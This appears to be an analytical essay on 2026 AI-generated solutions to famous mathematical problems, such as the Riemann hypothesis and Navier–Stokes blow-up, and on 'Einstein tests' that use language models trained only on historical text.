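The first famous problem was resolved on May 20, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of dots can be exactly one inch apart if you draw n dots on a sheet of paper. A 3-by-3 grid with one-inch spacing has 12 such pairs, and a large square grid has about two for every dot. Erdős showed that grids with carefully chosen spacing do somewhat better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

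Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that the algebraic number theory behind the proof was human work and very sophisticated, but that no human should get credit for the solution. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that another mathematician, Will Sawin, got an email about the proof at the start of a weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving on it. So at least one person could understand the method and extend it within days, although on the same problem.

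More results followed in July. The cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old, is the claim that any network without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut the network in two) has a set of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, to spend at least eight hours on the problem, and it produced a proof after one hour.

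On July 19, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting y² undoes this map. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches area near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. A counterexample has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place, and a computer algebra program can confirm both facts. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified the result by the next morning in London.

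Mathematicians learned little from the result. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, whose comments appear in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thought it mostly showed that there are a lot of polynomials. He compared it to Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured." You would want to learn something from the answer as well as have it.

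A much less famous result may turn out to be more useful than the single polynomial map that came from the celebrated conjecture. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, used ChatGPT to prove one of Erdős's conjectures. The proof relies on a method that no human had thought of, and experts believe the method may have further uses.

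### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on September 8, and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) notes that a dispute over credit began at once. The proof shows that blow-up can happen when an outside force pushes the fluid (Zador, *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*). The Clay Institute's rules allow a solution of this kind.

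Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations with extensive help from AI. In a post on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) explained that they had built on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. You start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and then you add a finer one. If the stages take half a second, a quarter of a second, an eighth and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one second. Humans devised the strategy, and the new work pushed it further than anyone had before. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, a blow-up with no outside force.

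Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so a proof wouldn't change their work much. The problem was valuable mainly because mathematicians expected to develop new methods while working on it.

OpenAI's solution shows how this can happen. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it. But a mathematician who studies the written proof to find a method is studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

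### The October release and what came of it

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on October 6. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts the number of significant results at 706. Most came from a single prompt, so people contributed very little beyond choosing the question. The sample Xie examined contained no new foundational theory.

One of the October arguments soon ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to a general version of the Riemann hypothesis and had troubled number theorists for most of a century. Two weeks later Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited mathematicians to explore such arguments by applying them to the older question of how many number systems of a particular type let every number factor into primes in only one way. The answer was already known to be nine, after mathematicians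 had spent decades ruling out a tenth. Tao wanted to use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

Alpöge used the argument as a starting point for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's own timeline begins with OpenAI's October announcement and ends on November 16, less than six weeks later. This is the strongest example so far of an AI-made technique passing the test for the middle tier, because someone at a rival company used it on a harder problem.

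### How the Riemann proof works

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their expected density. A zero with real part 0.6 would cause errors of very roughly x^0.6 in the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x. When x is a trillion, x^0.6 is about 16 million, whereas the hypothesis implies errors closer to x^0.5, or one million.

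*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Certain sums over the primes never rise much above x^0.5 throughout some very long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as you like.
2. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would push the sums above that ceiling in one of those stretches, so there is no such zero.
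3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. Since there are none to the right of 1/2, there are none to the left either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, and Alpöge traces that step to a technique Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969. Stepanov was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. But if the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, as (x − 3)^10 has at x = 3, then each solution counts as ten of the 1,000 zeros, and there can be at most 100 solutions.

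Arranging repeated zeros like these requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have in the ordinary sense. According to Alpöge, the solution was theta lifts, an existing way of turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

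### What the human guide contributed

Quanta Magazine observes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and steering Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude continued on its own. Alpöge also admits having little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude then used.

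A case in which Claude had less expert help offers a rough comparison. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That still left room for infinitely many exceptions, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

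Three months later there was a proof. Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference, but OpenAI had also published its Siegel argument in the meantime, and the model may have improved. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same model the October argument and a single prompt. No one has reported trying this.

### Did the proof need a new type of mathematics?

In March 2026 Tao told Patel that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. In the full remark, which Williams quotes, Tao adds that somebody might instead discover a new connection between two areas of mathematics that had seemed unrelated. By October Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050.

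Tao was clearly wrong about the date, but might still be right about what a proof would require. The alternative in the March remark seems to describe the proof better. Number theorists recognise many of the tools in the proof. In early expert reactions listed by Torres, Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

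Zador, who is not a mathematician, tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. Zador concludes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell.

These figures can't settle much. Zador's program assigned steps to fields by the names of the Lean files and of the results inside them, and a new idea would simply have gone into whichever old field had the most similar name. Some of the breadth may also be padding. Landymore reports that Alpöge admitted to making the proof long as a joke and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. (The announcement had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. The real figure was about 60,000.)

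On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million in the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the short version with six separate programs, and all of them accepted it. Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant for human readers.

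Readable accounts have begun to appear too, though none is complete. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also stops before the central arithmetic bound.

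Both accounts therefore explain the part of the proof that was already fairly easy to understand. If the proof contains a new type of mathematics, it is probably in the bound on the prime sums, and nobody has yet written out a full derivation of that bound in ordinary mathematical language. Zador's conclusion may be right, but it is based on the parts people have managed to read. Williams is more cautious and says the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to know whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

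There is already some evidence that the proof contains a reusable technique. The same argument proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions, and Alpöge expects to extend it further. But these cases are very close to the original problem, and so far only the people who found the method have extended it.

### Shorter proofs

The Riemann proof might suggest that AI solves famous problems through sheer length and breadth. Two other results from the same weeks suggest otherwise.

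The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its data a quantum computer needs to read. If the computer reads the data T times before answering yes or no, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of data. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, work out which remaining bit matters most, read that, and continue until the answer was nearly certain. On most inputs, the quantum computer would therefore not need exponentially fewer reads than the ordinary one.

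The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof in early November on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have read and understood it, so other people can reuse whatever is new in the argument.

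The other short proof deals with invariant subspaces. If you spin a globe, every point on its axis stays where it is, and every point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation, because the rotation never moves anything out of them. In a space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two) and complex coordinates, every linear operation has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at the origin. For decades nobody knew whether this was also true in Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. (The problem concerns operations that can't stretch vectors without limit, and subspaces that include their own boundary points.)

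On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operation with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. Anthropic's paper is five pages long, while the counterexample Per Enflo published in 1987 for a broader class of spaces took about 100.

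The finished argument is five pages long and specialists had missed it for decades, so it is hard to explain as brute force. But the model may well have tried an enormous number of ideas first, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell without a record of its failures. The paper contributes an example, but it hasn't obviously changed specialists' questions, because they were already asking which kinds of operation do have invariant subspaces. Its construction might be reusable, and because the paper is so short, specialists should find out much sooner than they will with the Riemann proof.

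### When a counterexample opens a field

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed on December 4. You can match a square to a circle continuously, but the corners prevent a smooth match. For shapes of up to three dimensions, a continuous match can always be replaced with a smooth one. The conjecture was that this also holds for the four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers in which an internal OpenAI model constructs "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

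A counterexample can deserve more than a low tier, even though it is only a single object. In 1956 John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions, where hardly anybody had suspected them. His discovery led topologists to ask how many different smooth structures a shape can have, and it helped to create a new branch of mathematics.

The new spheres are less likely to have that effect, because topologists have been asking about the four-dimensional case for decades. They had plenty of candidates for exotic spheres but no way to prove that any of them differed from the ordinary sphere. OpenAI's papers must contain a way to prove this, which is probably the part that others will want to reuse.

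### Applying the tests

The table gives a provisional tier for each result. "Lowest" means only that nobody has yet shown that the result meets the tests for a higher tier.

| Result in 2026 | Human input | Reuse so far | Tier so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance counterexample, May 20 | Choice of question, checking | Improved by Sawin within days | Probably technique |
| Jacobian counterexample, July 19 | Choice of question | None known | Lowest |
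| Forced Navier–Stokes blow-up, September 8 | Disputed | None clearly traced to OpenAI's proof | Unclear |
| October 6 release | Mostly a single prompt for each problem | Siegel argument led to the Riemann proof | Technique, for the best results |
| Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, early November | Choice of question, research system | Too early | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 20 | Expert guidance, apparently essential | Extended to close relatives of the problem | Probably technique |
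| Invariant subspace counterexample, December 2 | Choice of question, checking | Too early | Lowest |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres, December 4 | Not yet clear | Too early | Unclear, perhaps technique |

None of these results has yet met the test for a paradigm-level theory. That is weak evidence against the most recent ones, since mathematicians took decades to appreciate Galois's groups and have had only two weeks with the Riemann proof. It is a little stronger evidence against the results from May and July, which mathematicians have had longer to study.

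The table also shows that an AI's autonomy corresponds poorly to the tier of its contribution. The Riemann proof had the most human guidance and is among the most likely to contain an important technique, while the Jacobian counterexample, which Claude found alone, taught mathematicians very little. But the Siegel argument is a clear exception to this pattern, so these cases don't show that AI needs human guidance to invent.

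### How AI's papers differ from human ones

For a technique to spread, somebody has to explain it. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI texts with 58 human papers on the same 11 problems. AI had reported a solution or a substantial advance on each problem, including the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems. Computer models scored each text on six qualities. The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the human papers on a problem vary.

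| Quality | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

AI's texts did worst on explaining methods and raising further questions, which are roughly the qualities the two upper tiers depend on. The high score for connecting fields fits what experts noticed in the Riemann proof.

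Part of the gap has a less interesting explanation, though, which is that the human papers were about problems that were mostly still open at the time. Someone who hasn't solved a problem will naturally write about partial methods, their limits and what to try next, while someone who has solved it will announce the solution. A fairer comparison would use human papers that solved famous problems. Ding also measured word patterns and had complete AI texts for only five of the 11 problems. The study describes how companies and their models presented results in an early period, and Ding says it can't show how humans or AI think.

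### Has AI passed the top tier?

Quanta Magazine asks whether each new AI proof means that AI has solved a hard problem or that the problem was simpler than it seemed. There is now a strong case for the first view. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the most difficult mental pursuit. Another mathematician, Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, can think of nothing in the history of the subject comparable to the autumn of 2026.

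The best argument on this side comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes. For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss it as they could each earlier success, by saying that with so many famous open problems, a few were bound to suit AI.

That answers the charge of cherry-picking, and it is good evidence that AI can now solve some of the hardest problems. But it isn't evidence about which tier of contribution AI has reached. People chose the Riemann hypothesis because they expected that only a deep new theory could prove it, and we don't yet know whether they were right.

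On the second view, famous problems can be settled without any new theory. Five of the eight individual problems described here (all but the cycle double cover conjecture, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis) were settled by a counterexample or another explicit construction. Human mathematicians had developed most of the tools, and Zador compares the Riemann proof to the way Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching further than a person can. De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with the results, even though answers to so many old questions would normally be a reason to celebrate.

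The second view has better support for now, but it's easy to overstate. Work that introduces no new theory can still contain new techniques, as the Siegel argument does and the chain of theta lifts probably does. Sawin's quick improvement of the unit distance result shows that people can learn from at least some of this work. The comparison with Deep Blue also fits the five-page paper on invariant subspaces rather poorly.

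Either view is a problem for the depth hypothesis, which predicted a delay of years before AI solved problems that need new concepts. AI went from results of publication grade at best to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in nine months. If the proof contains a new type of mathematics, the delay was short. If it doesn't, the experts who were fairly sure that it would need one couldn't tell in advance whether the problem was deep, and a hypothesis about depth is little use for predicting what AI will do next.

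The results fit the checkability hypothesis well, since a computer could check every one of these proofs. They fit a rapid rise in general ability equally well, and we can't tell from mathematics alone which explanation is right. The results also can't refute a narrower version of the depth hypothesis, in which the difficult part is deciding what to ask. People had stated all of these problems precisely before any AI worked on them, 167 years before in Riemann's case, and nobody has yet reported an AI posing a question that a whole field then took up.

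## New theories: can AI rediscover relativity or propose something like it?

People had already posed every famous problem that AI solved in 2026. Testing whether AI can also come up with the question requires a different kind of task. Researchers can choose a theory that changed its field, give an AI only what scientists knew beforehand, and see whether it arrives at the theory. People call this the Einstein test because the usual example is relativity.

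### Two versions of the Einstein test

In the general version, a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything that scientists knew before it. The AI learns only from this collection. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, without pointing out the clues that later proved important. The AI can ask for experiments, and a human team supplies the results if the equipment of the period could have produced them. The AI passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it. An AI that passes could then try a forward-looking version, in which it has all of today's knowledge and must make a new breakthrough.

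Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a more specific version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train an AI only on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would consider it artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

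### What Einstein had in 1911

Einstein published special relativity in 1905. It says that nothing travels faster than light, which conflicts with Newton's theory that gravity acts instantly at any distance. In 1907 he had the idea that someone in free fall feels no gravity, so gravity and acceleration are equivalent. By 1911 he had used this to predict that the sun bends starlight, but he got only about half the right amount because he did not yet know that gravity curves space.

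The idea of curved space-time was therefore missing, along with equations for how much curvature a given mass produces. Most of the mathematics already existed. Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and two Italian mathematicians had worked out how to do calculus in them by 1900. Einstein learned about this work only in 1912, from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A model trained on a whole library might have an advantage here, since AI is already good at connecting distant fields in mathematics.

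The 1911 cutoff also makes Hassabis's test easier and less useful for testing the depth hypothesis, because the equivalence of gravity and acceleration was already in print by then. Zahavy thinks language models can't make that leap, but a model could pass the test without making it, so passing would not refute Zahavy's argument. A cutoff before 1907 would test the argument better.

Grading is hard because physicists proposed several theories of gravity between 1911 and 1915, and a model might reasonably propose any of them. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published one in 1913 that agreed with special relativity and that Einstein took seriously. The table compares some of these theories on two measurements, in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree). The first is the part of the drift in Mercury's orbit that the pull of the other planets doesn't explain.

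| Theory of gravity | Extra drift of Mercury's orbit per century | Bending of starlight at the sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0.87, if light falls as matter does |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Einstein, November 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | 1.75 |

Astronomers in 1911 already knew the size of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody measured the Sun's bending of starlight until 1919. Asking a model to predict effects like these would help examiners recognise a correct theory in unfamiliar notation. It would also let them give partial credit, whereas a pass-or-fail test would rate Nordström's incorrect theory of gravity no higher than gibberish.

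### Models trained on old text

Telling a current model to pretend that it is in an earlier year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments*. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on text from before a historical cutoff date. The table lists three of these models and their sizes in parameters (the numbers that a network learns).

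| Model | Parameters | Training text | Physics task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens, before 1900 | Explain observations that older physics could not |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700 to 1913 | None reported |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, before 1931 | None reported |

Only GPT-1900 has undergone anything like the Einstein test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built it for a project called Machina Mirabilis, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. After general training, he trained it further on old physics texts. The notes to one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describe a last stage of reinforcement learning in which the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics failed to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect.

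In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. The energy of each electron depends on the light's colour, not on its brightness as it should if light were simply a wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts and a packet of red light about 1.8. If an electron needs 2.3 electronvolts to escape, violet light can free it with up to 0.8 to spare, but red light can't free it, however bright it is.

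The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hla's model, when given the photoelectric effect, once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. For general relativity, Hla's prompt included the thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model mostly failed, and it tended to imitate the phrases of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

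Even the good answer may be an imitation, because the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in 1897, and a model trained on books from before 1900 could easily have picked up the phrase. The important part of Einstein's proposal was the link between energy and frequency, which let physicists calculate the effect of each colour of light. Without that link, the idea of pulses doesn't explain why dim violet light can knock electrons out of a metal when bright red light can't.

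Talkie can't take Hassabis's test because its training text, from before 1931, contains general relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests asking instead whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. So far its developers have published a test of programming, a skill that no book of 1930 teaches. The model saw a few example programs in Python and then had to write new ones. In one success, it was given a program that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet and wrote the program that shifts them back, which required changing one plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

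TypewriterLM has a more suitable cutoff of 1913, two years before Einstein finished general relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Einstein test as a use for such models, but its experiments deal with language and how well the model keeps to its cutoff.

### Checking for later knowledge

If an account of relativity slipped into the training text, a model might pass by remembering it. One check for such leaks measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years:

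**bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes**

Even an increase from 1.0 to 1.5 bits per byte makes a 100-byte sentence about a million billion times less probable. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise around the cutoffs of the historical models they tested. Their modern comparison model showed no such rise.

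A few leaks may not show up in an average, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain individual events. The figures below are for versions trained to answer questions, and an explanation counts as correct even if it omits the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff that it could explain | Events after the cutoff that it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
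| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low scores in the last column don't prove that the training text is free of leaks, because a model that retains little of its training text would score low even with leaks. TypewriterLM could explain only about a fifth of the events that its training text should cover. If it can explain the same share of leaked events, its score of 0.6% suggests that its training text covers about 3% of later events. The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, or lower if some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

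Leaks have mundane causes, such as a library filing every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, which can make a volume from the 1960s appear to predate 1913. Luo and colleagues traced their model's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this kind of error. Talkie also has leaked information about the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws.

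Late documents are hard to identify and remove. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes searching a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 for words that would reveal them. "Gestapo" was a reliable sign of a later document, but "Stalin" was not, because it appeared as a surname in newspapers in 1914. Dates were also unreliable, since scanning software had misread 1289 in an old encyclopedia as 1989. After the cleaning, about 0.04% of the collection was still text that was certainly too late, including translations of Proust from the 1930s.

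Even that would be a lot for an Einstein test. If the same share of TypewriterLM's text were written after its cutoff date, it would come to about 22 million tokens, or a couple of hundred books, and one popular book on relativity could spoil the result. General questions about historical events might not reveal such a book, so it would make sense to ask the model directly about evidence for relativity, such as the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers first measured the bending of starlight.

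Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers used one current Claude model to grade its answers and another to chat with it. A grader trained on modern physics might reward steps towards relativity even if nobody intended it to. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this risk by limiting TypewriterLM's sample answers to words from the old source text and a short list of common words.

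### Weak models and strong hints

GPT-1900's failure is very weak evidence of what AI in general can do, because a model that can't do school science shouldn't be expected to discover relativity. Luo and colleagues tested several models on multiple-choice school science questions. On the harder ones, the basic version of GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about what it would get by guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 51.6%.

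Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the questions. Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions of a different test, about how everyday situations continue, in the style of the 1800s. GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left GPT-1900 18 points behind.

Today's best models are much stronger at physics. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 were real physics errors by the AI, and most of the problems were in the tests. After the researchers corrected the questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. But these models were all trained on text about relativity, so they can't be used to test whether AI could rediscover it.

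More historical text would help only up to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of that text would be full of scanning errors. In their experiments, training on ordinary scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had typed out, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Developers could make the model more capable by adding training on mathematical problems that a computer can check, since a proof checker contains no physics. But they would have to exclude any mathematics that physicists developed because of relativity.

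A success would also prove little if the prompt supplied the hard part. Hla named the photoelectric effect and described the lift in the prompts, but in 1900 nobody knew which puzzles would overturn physics. Suppose physicists then had 200 unexplained observations, and a new theory depended on combining the right two. Naming those two in the prompt would remove the need to search 19,900 possible pairs. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha goes further, claiming that no scientist of the time could have written a comprehensible prompt that led to discoveries such as calculus, evolution or special relativity.

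The examiners can also help the model after it has answered. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and a physicist picks out the one that sounds like Einstein, the physicist has supplied the judgement that the test was supposed to measure. The result would be much more impressive if the model chose one theory from its attempts and explained why it was better than the rest.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

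Researchers can avoid the problem of leaks by asking a smaller question, which is whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its predictions. Kepler and Newton show the difference. Kepler's third law gives the length of a planet's year, T, from its average distance to the sun, a. If we measure T in Earth years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance, the law is

**T² = a³**

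Newton's theory gives the same result for our solar system, but adds the mass of the star, M, in multiples of the sun's mass:

**T² = a³ / M**

For planets around the sun, M is 1 and the two formulas agree. Around a star four times as heavy, a planet at the Earth's distance orbits in six months, but Kepler's formula still gives a year. Newton's law also covers tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's does not. A test that uses only the planets of our solar system therefore can't show which of the two laws a model has learned.

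MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes a study by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at Harvard and MIT that tested models on this difference. The team measured what it called inductive bias, a model's tendency to give answers that fit the real structure of its world when generalising from limited data. In one of the simplest worlds, a frog moves along a row of lily pads, calling out "left", "right" or "stay", and the model has to work out the layout of the pads from the calls. Models did well with two or three positions but got worse as the number grew. In the board game Othello, they accurately predicted which moves were legal but reconstructed the arrangement of the pieces poorly.

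The team also trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. 张 reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not automatically lead to a theory, but weaker evidence about what AI can do when asked for one. Training rewarded the model for correct predictions, so it had no incentive to find one law for all the systems if separate rules worked well enough. Vafa says the study tested only whether models had gone from prediction to theory so far, not whether they could. Mullainathan suggests judging models by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by accuracy.

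One way to test whether an AI can discover new theories is to invent a world with unfamiliar laws, let the AI experiment in it, and score its predictions and explanations separately. Nobody has published the answer, so the AI can't remember it, and researchers can test the strongest current models. But the designers choose laws they can write down, which makes an invented world easier than one whose basic concepts nobody has thought of yet.

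### From equations to predictions

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, published in July 2026, argues that the same gap between prediction and theory is opening across AI for physics, as systems that only predict overshadow those that look for equations. The paper attributes this more to incentives than to technology. Developers have learned that huge amounts of data and computing power usually beat carefully designed theories, and an accurate forecast is useful even if no one understands it.

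The paper raises the concern that a system of this kind can't bring about a revolution in Kuhn's sense. When a theory makes a wrong prediction, physicists can ask which of its assumptions is at fault, but developers correct a large neural network by retraining it, and there may be no faulty assumption that anyone can identify.

One paper sorts discoveries in physics into three categories: new solutions and capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. General relativity belongs in the last category, and the paper finds no example of an AI producing a discovery of that kind. It argues that new ideas are easy to produce but that judging which are worth years of work is difficult, and that physicists rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most people find reasonable, and a revolutionary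 theory looks unreasonable at first.

The trend is debatable because it rests on a selection of prominent systems, and some of the latest results go against it. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a recent example on each side. The General Physics Transformer, which fits the trend, learned from simulations to predict fluids, shock waves and heat flow, including in conditions that were new to it. The counterexample is GPT-5.2 Pro, which helped physicists simplify formulas for collisions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, and find a general formula that an OpenAI model then proved. That formula is as explicit as a textbook formula, though it works within existing theory.

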